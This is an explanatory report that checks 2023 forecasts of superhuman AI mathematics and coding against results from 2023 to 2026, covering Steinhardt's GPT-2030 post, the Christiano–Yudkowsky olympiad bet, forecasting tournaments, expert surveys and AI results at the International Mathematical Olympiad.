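# Forecasts of superhuman AI mathematics and coding, checked against results from 2023 to 2026

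## What was predicted in 2023 and what would count as coming true

Large language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage one word fragment at a time. Their makers did not at first design them for mathematics, and in March 2021 the best published score on a standard set of high-school competition problems was 6.9%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to prime numbers. Models also got much better at writing software over the same years.

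*What will GPT-2030 look like?* was one of the boldest early forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published it as a blog post on 7 June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest model. He used measurable trends to estimate the abilities of a hypothetical language model in 2030, which he called GPT2030.

### How Steinhardt made the forecast

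GPT-4 had surprised many people, and an earlier Google model, Minerva, had surprised Steinhardt and many competitive forecasters. He blamed what he called zeroth-order forecasting, which means looking at what current systems can do and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable. In a fast-moving field, this underestimates progress. He proposed first-order forecasting instead, which means measuring the past rate of progress, extending it forward, and adjusting for any reasons to expect a slowdown or a speed-up.

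Steinhardt's earlier post, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, gives the full arithmetic for one case, MATH, which is a benchmark of about 12,000 school-level competition problems. The best score rose from 6.9% on 5 March 2021 to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, which he counted as roughly 2.9 percentage points a month. Twelve more months at that pace would give 85.1% by the end of June 2023. He expected slower progress, because on other datasets a huge first gain had usually been followed by slower ones. He guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, which would add about 21 points (0.6 × 2.9 × 12) for a score of 71%. He also listed improvements that looked easy to make, such as a better rule for choosing among a model's candidate answers and longer training on mathematical text, and his median for their combined effect was again 21 points. After adjusting slightly towards the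 forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, he settled on a median of 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

Extrapolating benchmark scores works well for predicting a percentage one year ahead, but it is not enough for a forecast to 2030, because a score cannot pass 100%. A forecaster can use the trend in MATH results to estimate roughly when models will approach that limit. Steinhardt had to use his judgement to predict whether such a model would prove theorems better than a professor.

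Readers also objected at the time that the forecast assumed larger models of the same design would keep improving, although experiments had shown such models learning shortcuts on multi-step problems instead of the general procedure. That would be a good reply to an argument from size alone, but progress on MATH also had other sources. Steinhardt attributed Minerva's jump to a combination of prompts that made it write out its steps, technical text that earlier data collections had filtered out, and a vote among many attempted answers. Anyone who extends the trend is assuming that researchers will keep finding improvements of this kind, which seemed reasonable in 2023.

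### What models could do in June 2023

For mathematics, the main evidence was Minerva's score of 50% on the MATH benchmark. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) had the model attempt each problem 64 times and took its most common answer. With a single attempt, it scored 33.6%. They marked an attempt as correct if its final answer matched the reference answer, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

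Steinhardt described 50% as better than most human competitors. The benchmark was published with little data on human performance. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reports a trial in which university students attempted 20 of the problems. One who did not like mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Minerva's score falls between the two, nearer the first student's. Grading covered only final answers, so the score was little evidence of ability to write proofs, which have no final number to compare.

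The evidence on coding was mixed. Steinhardt's post cited a study in which GPT-4 beat a strong human baseline on LeetCode, a website of interview-style practice problems, using problems posted after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives weaker results from the same site: GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones, and 3 of 45 hard ones.

GPT-4 did even worse on Codeforces, a website that holds weekly programming contests with tens of thousands of entrants. Competitors typically get five to ten problems and about three hours. Each problem describes a task in several paragraphs, usually as part of an irrelevant story, and the competitor must find an algorithm that runs within a time limit and implement it without errors. A server runs every submission against hidden tests, and wrong submissions carry a penalty. Competitors have ratings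 that rise and fall with their results, as in chess. OpenAI put GPT-4's rating at 392, below the fifth percentile.

For contest programming, Steinhardt used AlphaCode, a specialised system from DeepMind, which he placed level with the median Codeforces competitor. AlphaCode writes a very large number of candidate programs for each problem, discards those that fail the worked examples in the problem statement, groups the rest by behaviour and submits a few. The one general model he cited ranked near the bottom of the contest table and AlphaCode near the middle, so his forecast of superhuman coding in 2030 depends almost entirely on the steep rate at which both kinds of system were improving.

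### Three claims of unequal strength

The main claim is that GPT2030 "will likely be superhuman at various specific tasks", including coding and mathematics. Nobody can check this claim on its own, because it doesn't specify which humans GPT2030 would have to outperform.

He was more exact about mathematics. He expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems, meaning precise statements that someone else has already formulated. A test could settle this, because the forecast is about one activity and a known group of people.

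The post makes a much larger claim towards the end, that GPT2030 "could automate almost all mathematics research". The word "could" makes this claim more tentative, but research involves much more than proving given statements. He made no matching claim for programming. He discussed programming at work in the context of machine learning, where he expected GPT2030 to run experiments on its own and produce the plots and write-ups, while graduate students and research scientists would give direction and judge the results.

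Steinhardt was also surer of some of his three claims than others. He wrote "I personally expect" in the sentence about theorems, and gave the probability as 50% in a footnote.

### Better than which humans?

People have used "superhuman" to mean at least three things: better than most professionals at a task, better than the best individual alive (as chess programs are), or better than a skilled worker at the whole job, including the parts that tests don't cover. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton asks mathematicians to imagine an extreme form of the third meaning, in which AI systems are vastly more capable than people at every mathematical task, from proving theorems to building theories and explaining them.

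How AlphaCode's results are judged depends heavily on which reading is chosen. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) entered it in ten simulated Codeforces contests with more than 5,000 participants each. They estimated its rating at 1238, higher than 72% of the users who had entered any contest in the previous six months. If those users stand in for the professionals, AlphaCode was better than most of them but far below the best individual. The results don't show whether it could do the whole job, because a contest entrant never has to maintain old code or find out what a client wants.

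Even the meaning of "most" depends on which programmers are counted. In the same ten contests, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of entrants, a little below the middle. Li and colleagues suspect that stronger programmers compete more often, which would make the entrants in a given contest better on average than the recent users as a whole. They add that all of these users chose to try competitive programming, which most programmers do not.

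Steinhardt's claim about theorems uses the first reading, in which AI outperforms most professionals. On coding he sometimes set a higher standard. He thought a score of 80% on APPS, a hard set of programming problems, would exceed all but the very best humans. His claim about automating research would come true only if AI could do the whole job.

### The test in footnote 6

Steinhardt gave a 50% probability that GPT2030 would outperform the median member of UC San Diego's mathematics faculty at proving five theorem statements chosen at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. In a footnote, he defines this as proving a larger fraction of the theorems than the median faculty member does and taking less than the median time on the ones it proves.

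The design has two features that much of the later evidence lacks: the problems are drawn at random, and mathematicians work on the same ones. The random draw stops anyone from choosing problems that a model happens to have solved. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that much of the public record is selective in this way, since people announce successes and not failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made.

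It also has weaknesses. Most members of a mathematics department do not work in combinatorics, so the median professor might well prove at most one of the five statements, and a model could then win by proving two. That would still meet the wording "most professional mathematicians", but it is easier than beating combinatorialists at combinatorics. With only five problems, one lucky proof could decide the result. The footnote also sets no time limit for the professors, who have other work to do.

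The biggest weakness of Steinhardt's test is that statements in a journal come with published proofs, which a model may have read in training or may find with a search. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by using only questions that had come up in its eleven mathematicians' own research, that they had already solved, and whose answers they had never put on the internet. Steinhardt's test would need a similar rule, such as using only papers accepted but not yet public. It would also need professors willing to compete against a model, who are harder to find than theorem statements. Similar trials now exist: *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses a random sample of human-made conjectures, and *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) uses ten more unpublished statements.

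### Automatic checking, Lean and SWE-bench

Why did Steinhardt expect mathematics in particular to fall so far? He thought a model like GPT2030 would most affect tasks that meet three conditions:

- The task draws on skills at which the model is strong compared with people.
- It needs no outside data except what someone can collect readily and quickly, which excludes most physical experiments.
- It splits in advance into subtasks that the model performs reliably, or else it has a clear, automatic measure of success that can steer the model.

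He wrote that mathematics research readily meets all three conditions, because the model would be very good at it, the work consists of thinking and writing, and we know when a theorem has been proved.

Mathematicians would quibble with that last part. Liu, who builds proving systems at Stanford, says one difficulty of research is that nobody can easily confirm that a long proof is fully correct. Tao mentions that every mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary mathematics, human referees check proofs, and they are slow and sometimes wrong.

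Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check a proof's logic in place of a human referee. The mathematician writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal notation, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks each logical step. A shared library called Mathlib already holds much of the undergraduate curriculum and a fair amount of graduate material for new proofs to build on. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions as written, but a person still has to read those definitions and judge whether they capture what the mathematician meant. Steinhardt counted autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean, among the easy gains still to come.

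In software, automated tests serve a similar purpose, with weaker guarantees. SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that first appeared in October 2023, a few months after Steinhardt's post, uses them to grade fixes for real problems reported in public software projects. The model receives the report and the project's code and must write a change that fixes the fault. The graders then run the project's tests to see whether the fault is gone and everything else still works. This is closer to a programmer's daily work than a Codeforces problem is, because the code is large and other people wrote it. It is still only part of the job, because someone has already found and described the fault. A change can also pass the tests even if no colleague would accept it.

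Steinhardt named autonomy as the main bottleneck. Models in 2023 got stuck after a few thousand words of reasoning, and he guessed very roughly that GPT2030 would work for the equivalent of several human days before it needed a reset or outside steering. That is hard to reconcile with the claim about almost all of mathematics research, where a person may explore a problem for months or years. The two are consistent only if the long work can be split into short pieces, or if a checker like Lean can keep the model on track from one piece to the next.

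### A proved statement and a piece of research

A checker exists for theorem proving, so the difficulty lies in the rest of research. Abouzaid and colleagues describe finding and proving the answer to a well-formed question as the last and best-specified stage, after someone has chosen the question and developed the definitions and theory around it. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman proved it after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a process that describes how such objects change. A test in the style of footnote 6 starts only after this earlier work is done.

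Liu divides research into six stages: discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. Tao concentrates on what happens after the proof, when other mathematicians must be able to follow it, use it in their own work and eventually rework it into the form taught in textbooks.

Steinhardt's condition about data also holds for inventing definitions, since that too is thinking and writing and needs no laboratory. His condition about feedback does not hold, because no program can check whether a definition is fruitful, and mathematicians themselves may need years to find out. His claim about well-posed theorems could therefore come true in full without settling the claim about research.

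Contest results are even less direct evidence of superhuman mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition in which high-school students write complete proofs for six problems worth seven points each. Steinhardt quoted 2028 as Metaculus's median year for an AI gold medal. *First Proof* calls contest questions an artificial domain, and Liu compares competitions to chess because the syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive of old problems to train on.

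*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) rates the olympiad much more highly. Only the top twelfth of contestants win gold, the organisers filter out any problem too close to a known one, and a gold medallist is 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as a PhD graduate of a top-ten mathematics programme. The filter is a good reason to doubt that a model's solutions were memorised. The Fields Medal figure is weaker evidence about models because it describes people. Teenagers who win gold tend to have other qualities that researchers need, such as curiosity and the patience to stay with a problem for years. Nobody had shown in 2023 that olympiad skill comes with those qualities in a language model, and Steinhardt himself warned that models have a different profile of skills from ours.

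### Right about the ability, late about the date

Steinhardt called the properties of GPT2030 his median bet, meaning he thought the real models of 2030 were about as likely to exceed his description as to fall short of it. If some model meets the claim about well-posed theorems in 2026, his prediction for 2030 is almost sure to come true on that point, and it would count as a hit in a simple tally of hits and misses.

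The same forecast would be wrong about speed. The ability he expected as the middle outcome for 2030 would have arrived in about half the time, leaving years for further improvement, so the models of 2030 would probably land high in the range he thought possible. Anyone who had used the post to plan, such as a department deciding whom to hire or a student choosing a thesis, would have prepared for the right abilities several years late.

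A reader of the post argued that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, the models of 2027 would already speed it up substantially, so GPT2030's abilities would appear before 2030. Hilton had expected superhuman mathematical AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, but about a year later he wrote that if anything he had underestimated the pace.

The forecast in footnote 6 is harder to fault. Steinhardt gave GPT2030 a 50% chance of beating the professors, and one win or loss cannot show whether that was a good estimate. Judging it would take many forecasts with probabilities attached, preferably from many people.

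## Bets, tournaments and expert surveys: the probabilities and how they scored

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Forecasters had been making numerical predictions about AI reaching that standard for more than four years. The medal is the best case for comparing forecasters, because several people and groups had given probabilities for nearly the same event.

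### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued about how suddenly AI would improve. They wanted to find a prediction they disagreed on that could be checked within a few years. At the time, Metaculus users gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky thought that was too low and put the chance at 16% or more.

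In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and work under its time limits. He had started at 4%, but raised his estimate after imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on ten past papers. Gold looked unlikely on four of them, tough but possible on four more, and within reach on two. He had also forgotten how often four solved problems are enough for gold. A bronze or silver, which he put at maybe 20%, would not have surprised him.

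His 4% was for a harder feat, solving the single hardest problem on the paper. He defined that problem in advance to avoid a dispute later. It is number 6, unless number 6 is geometry, or number 3 is combinatorics and number 6 is algebra, in which case it is number 3. The exceptions reflect which problems he expected to be easy for machines. A program can solve most olympiad geometry and a good deal of algebra by calculation, while combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements, more often needs a new idea.

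| Contest | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | "Hardest" under the rule | Did an AI solve it in the contest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | Problem 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | Problem 6 | No |

The exception for algebra mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system that writes its proofs in Lean, solved problem 6 but failed on problem 3. If Christiano had written "problem 6" without the exception, he would have had to argue that AlphaProof didn't count because it ran for longer than the contest allows. There was nothing to argue about in 2025, because no language model found even the right answer to problem 6, let alone a proof, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

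Yudkowsky gave a more accurate probability for the gold medal than Christiano did. Christiano was right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but the two can't be compared on that because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it.

Readers of the 2022 post disagreed about whether solving the "hardest" problem or winning gold would be easier for AI. One would have bet on the "hardest" problem, because the olympiad's organisers don't much care whether a problem is easy for machines. This reader cited a 2005 inequality that a program could prove in one line by writing an expression as a sum of squares. Another reader, who had sat on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest, expected gold to be easier. This reader thought a dedicated system might score 35 points out of 42 on the 2015 paper without being remotely able to do the combinatorics in problem 6.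 In 2025 the gold-winning models scored 35 points and missed problem 6, which was also combinatorics.

The 2025 paper was also unusual in a way that helped both men. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team, which start at about 5 for the easiest problems. Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000. The other was rated 50, a level that only two earlier problems in that period had reached. On an ordinary paper, with two easy, two medium and two hard problems, the models might have missed gold, or they might have been able to solve the hardest problem.

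### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, a larger group considered the same question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants made predictions about threats to humanity and then tried to change each other's minds. Some were superforecasters, who had predicted unusually accurately in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

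Superforecasters had given the gold medal a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. Most of them had more evidence than Christiano did, since Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark came early in the tournament, but the superforecasters' final probability was still less than a third of his. Progress on MATH also surprised the superforecasters, who had given a probability of 9.3% to the score that models went on to reach. The experts had given it 21.4%.

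The gap was similar on two other tests of language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the superforecasters gave the actual result a 7.2% probability and the experts gave it 25%. On QuALITY, which tests reading of long passages, the figures were 20.1% and 43.5%.

### What the gold medal cost each forecaster

The log score measures these misses in a common unit, bits, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event probability *p* scores −log₂(*p*) bits if it happens and −log₂(1 − *p*) bits if it does not. When the event happens, a forecast of 50% scores one bit, 25% scores two, and each further halving adds another.

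| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Cost if it happens (bits) | Cost if it doesn't (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 | 0.03 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 3.5 | 0.13 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 | 0.25 |

Every forecaster in the table thought gold unlikely and was penalized when an AI won it. The superforecasters scored 2.8 bits worse than Yudkowsky. Had no AI won gold, they would have scored only about 0.2 bits better than him. Forecasts of rare events have this asymmetry because a very low probability improves the score slightly almost every time but worsens it a lot when the event happens.

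Yudkowsky finished one bit ahead of Christiano because his 16% forecast of a gold medal was twice Christiano's 8%. Christiano had calculated beforehand that gold would give Yudkowsky one bit of credit, while no gold would give Christiano about an eighth of a bit, since log₂(0.92/0.84) is 0.13. The expected gains are equal if the probability of gold is 11.6%, so anyone who thought gold more likely than that should have expected Yudkowsky's forecast to score better.

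In the simplest treatment, one bit of evidence means that an onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano moved this advice from the body of his post to a footnote after a reader called it far too strong. The reader would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by something like 5%, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, while onlookers wanted to know whose overall view of AI was right.

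A single gold medal is also weak evidence about whose probability was better. Events with a true probability of 8% happen about one time in twelve, so the medal is quite compatible with Christiano's number having been correct. If 16% was right instead, and the two men bet on a long series of unrelated questions with the same disagreement, Yudkowsky would gain an average of 0.05 bits per question (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). He would need about twenty questions to gain one bit and nearly ninety to reach odds of twenty to one in his favour, which is more such bets than anyone has.

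The tournament has more questions, but they are not fully independent. Across the gold medal, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY questions, the product of the experts' probabilities is about 65 times the superforecasters', a lead of six bits. All four outcomes depended on how fast AI systems improved at reasoning and reading, so a forecaster who underestimated that pace would score badly on all four. The experts' lead is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the outcomes were unrelated.

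One event can be good evidence about the world, whether or not it shows who forecasts well. Christiano wrote in advance that an olympiad win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. Yudkowsky gave the better probability for the olympiad, but that alone is little reason to share his fears about human extinction. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

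### Metaculus, Manifold and the small print

The Metaculus median moved from 2039 in November 2021 to 2028 in June 2023, when Steinhardt quoted it. By October 2024, three months after AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard, the median for Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026. It changed little after that. A later median, from 284 forecasters, was 7 April 2026, with the middle half of the probability between February 2025 and March 2028. In early July 2025, days before the contest, the median was 21 June 2026.

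The gold medals of July 2025 did not settle this question, because it requires an open-source AI and OpenAI's and Google's models were closed. They therefore don't establish that the median was only eleven months late. The open-source condition goes back to the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by researchers in formal mathematics, which called for a program that receives the problems in Lean, returns proofs in Lean, and is public before the first day of the contest. Requiring early release would stop a company from tuning its system after seeing the problems. When Yudkowsky noticed the requirement in 2021, he called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast as the capability existing by the end of 2025. Someone else in the same discussion guessed that most Metaculus forecasters had never noticed it.

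The 2025 result was very different from what the Grand Challenge required. OpenAI's announcement, copied in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes a general reasoning model that read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet. Under a strict reading, it would have failed the Grand Challenge both because the model was closed and because it produced no Lean proofs. Christiano had already said he would concede the bet whether the AI worked in a formal language or a natural one.

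Christiano's concession also mattered to traders on Manifold, a website for betting mostly with play money. Its market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve to yes if either he or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders argued at length about the deadline, because Christiano had written about an AI built before the contest and Yudkowsky about a capability existing by the end of 2025. Soon after the market opened in 2022, one trader bet it down from 58% to 40%. The price was about 70% in the autumn of 2024, but despite further progress in AI it had fallen to 45% by 12 July 2025, days before the contest. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market resolved to yes once Christiano confirmed the result.

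Some Metaculus questions differed only in how public the AI had to be. In early July 2025, the median date for gold by any publicly available language model was 10 January 2026, five months before the median for an open-source one. At the same time, forecasters on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave a 17% chance that someone would win the prize in 2025, which would require a publicly shared model. That forecast is compatible with Manifold's 45%, which was for a different event, because a company can win gold without sharing its model publicly.

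Willison (2025) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* on 27 November that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model for anyone to download, with a paper claiming a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. The problems and their solutions had been public for four months by then, which would disqualify the model under the Grand Challenge's rule even if the test was honest.

In a matching question on programming, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), 41 Metaculus users forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics. In December 2024 the median forecast was 25 February 2026, and forecasters put only a 25% chance on gold before 26 March 2025. The question resolved as of 3 February 2025, more than two years after it opened and more than a year before the median date.

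### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers as a group expected even slower progress in mathematics, though this was much less true of coding. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues. It asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task, each giving three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The headline date is when the average curve reaches 50%.

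| Task | Date at which the average reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates | Within ten years, so by 2033 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 years, about 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in today's top mathematics journals | 22 years, about 2045 |
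| Solve long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 27 years, about 2050 |

Respondents expected a machine to build a working website almost two decades before it could prove a theorem good enough for a top journal. They put the two research-level mathematics tasks last of the 39, behind installing the electrical wiring in a new home, which they expected in 17 years. Steinhardt had expected mathematics research to be unusually easy to automate. Judging by their dates, the respondents either disagreed or gave his reasons little weight.

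The mathematics dates have not held up well. In a paper quoted by Willison, DeepSeek claims a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, though again the problems were already public. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 stands, the date of 2050 was about 24 years too late. The error is slightly larger if measured from when the proof became feasible, which was presumably some months before a laboratory produced it. A sceptic could object that a mathematician worked with the model on that proof, and that respondents meant a machine that could solve such problems regularly. The second objection is hard to dismiss, because the survey item refers to "problems" in the plural.

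The exact years deserve little weight because they depended heavily on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year at which a probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and the other half for the probability in fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. On the question of when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, this change alone moved the 50% date from 17 years away to 34. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved it from 2047 to 2116, a gap the surveyors could not explain, since the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

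Changes from one survey to the next are more trustworthy, because the wording barely changes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. The expected date for machines to outperform people at every task moved much further. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the fourth survey, gives that date as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024.

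That fourth survey collected answers in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026, an unusually long delay. The surveyors invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. They suspect that people at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to select invitees. Those people also see new models first, so more answers from them would probably have made the forecast dates earlier.

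### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2040

In June 2025, the institute behind the 2022 tournament started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In one of the first rounds, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave about 30% or less. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000 for solving each of the seven prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

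The wording allows for substantial help, so a proof found jointly by a mathematician and a model would count. A stricter Metaculus question requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed outlet. A joint proof could therefore settle the first forecast and leave the Metaculus question open for years.

If the Riemann proof holds, the median expert, who gave it a 60% chance, receives a penalty of only 0.7 bits. The penalty is 0.3 bits for someone who gave 81% and 1.7 for someone who gave 30%. These are good scores, even though the timing probably astonished the forecasters, because the question asked only whether the event would happen before the end of 2040. A forecaster who expected it in 2039 scores the same as one who expected it in 2026. If the chance is the same each year, 60% over the fifteen years works out to about 6% a year, which leaves less than 10% for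 the period up to the end of 2026. Scored on that basis, the median expert's penalty would be more than three bits, about the same as Christiano's on the gold medal.

LEAP's forecast for 2040 still implied much faster progress than the AI researchers' 50% date of 2050 for long-standing problems. Some of the difference must come from the wording, since LEAP asked about helping with a proof, which is easier than finding one. LEAP's experts also answered around the time of the olympiad golds or soon after, when it had become much harder to doubt that a language model could write a long correct proof.

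### Why so many forecasts were too low

Part of the explanation is that people were watching the wrong kind of system. The medal went to general language models, which wrote in prose and met the time limit. Christiano had judged past papers by imagining a theorem prover with special routines for geometry and inequalities, and traders did much the same after AlphaProof's silver medal. One Manifold trader expected that the winner "won't be just an LLM". Others raised sensible doubts about AlphaProof. They worried that it could not fit its days of searching into the contest's hours, that the paper might have the wrong mix of problems, or that Google might not pay to run it again. In early 2025, Manifold traders also pointed to its weakness at combinatorics, another reasonable concern.

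Yudkowsky gave a higher probability because he thought the future was hard to predict and spread his probability widely, so a sudden success in theorem proving would surprise him less. His estimate did not depend on any theory of how a machine would win a gold medal. He also said he could rarely find an event within five years that he would put at 75% and Christiano at 25%. Christiano accepted in advance that a gold medal would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's outlook and a sign that his own margins of error were too narrow.

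The superforecasters' 2.3% probably comes partly from a habit of expecting little change, which usually serves them well. Most dramatic events that people ask about do not happen on schedule, and in the tournament a rule that always predicted no change beat the individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of unlikely events on the list, which did not occur, and partly to quantities that changed slowly. The same habit leads to bad forecasts on the few questions where a technology is moving fast.

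The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so their errors on AI do not mean they should simply have expected more progress from technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes a year from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts, but the actual amount was 10,000.

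This makes the experts' more accurate forecasts on AI less impressive. They expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, but it happened only in AI. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so knowledge of the subject gave the experts no clear advantage. Both groups were far more accurate than members of the public, so forecasting skill did matter.

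A simple extension of past trends also beat the individual forecasters. The median of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical member, but even it did not clearly beat the trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for benchmarks related to AI research, made one year ahead, were mostly on target. Both results give some support to Steinhardt's first-order forecasting, at least for quantities that people have already been measuring.

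Christiano remarked in 2022 that he had almost no trend to extrapolate for the olympiad gold medal, because few people had worked seriously on theorem proving. New models were each scored on the MATH benchmark, but there were no comparable olympiad results until AlphaProof solved four problems in 2024, a year before the medal.

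## Mathematics olympiads: results under contest conditions, 2024 to 2026

Forecasters had bet on a gold medal, which depends on the other contestants' scores as well as the solver's. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours on consecutive days, with three problems in each. They come in national teams of up to six but work alone. Markers give little partial credit, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of a problem's seven points (Epoch AI, 2025).

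The problems usually get harder through each day, from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 6. Even the easy ones are beyond most high-school students. Epoch AI guessed that problems 1 and 4 might be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate, while 3 and 6 are sometimes very difficult even for professional mathematicians.

The organisers choose the medal cutoffs after the marking. About half of the contestants get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so gold goes to about one contestant in twelve. There is no tie-break, so contestants with the same score get the same medal. In 2025 the gold cutoff was 35 points, and all 46 contestants with exactly that score won gold. In 2026 the cutoff was 29. A program's medal therefore depends partly on luck, because a paper may be hard for teenagers and easy for machines, or the reverse.

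### 2024: four problems in formal language

Google DeepMind tried the 2024 problems with two specialised systems. AlphaProof, which is built partly from a language model, writes its proofs only in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry, in a separate language that Google devised for the purpose. People first translated the official problems by hand for both systems. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), an article from a company that makes AI coding tools.

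AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4. The four complete solutions were worth 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

Almost no human contestants solved problem 6, so it was the most impressive of the four. Contestants had to prove that any function with one given property must also have another. Human solvers build up general facts about such a function, perhaps starting with the fact that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly to work through a long list of cases. Its proof was valid, but Epoch AI pointed out that it resembles none of the seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide. Epoch AI suspected that such repetitive casework would make little progress on most interesting mathematics.

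That is a fair worry about research, where people want to learn something from a proof. It matters less for Steinhardt's claim about well-posed theorems, because an ugly proof would count as much as an elegant one in his test.

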